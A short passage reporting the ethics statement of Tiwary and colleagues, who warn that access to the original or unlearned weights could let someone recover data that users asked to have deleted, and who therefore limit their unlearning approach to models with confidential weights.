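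Tiwary and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that someone who obtained the original or the unlearned weights could in theory exploit the widened gap to extract the data that people had asked the company to delete. They therefore consider their approach suitable only for models whose weights stay confidential.
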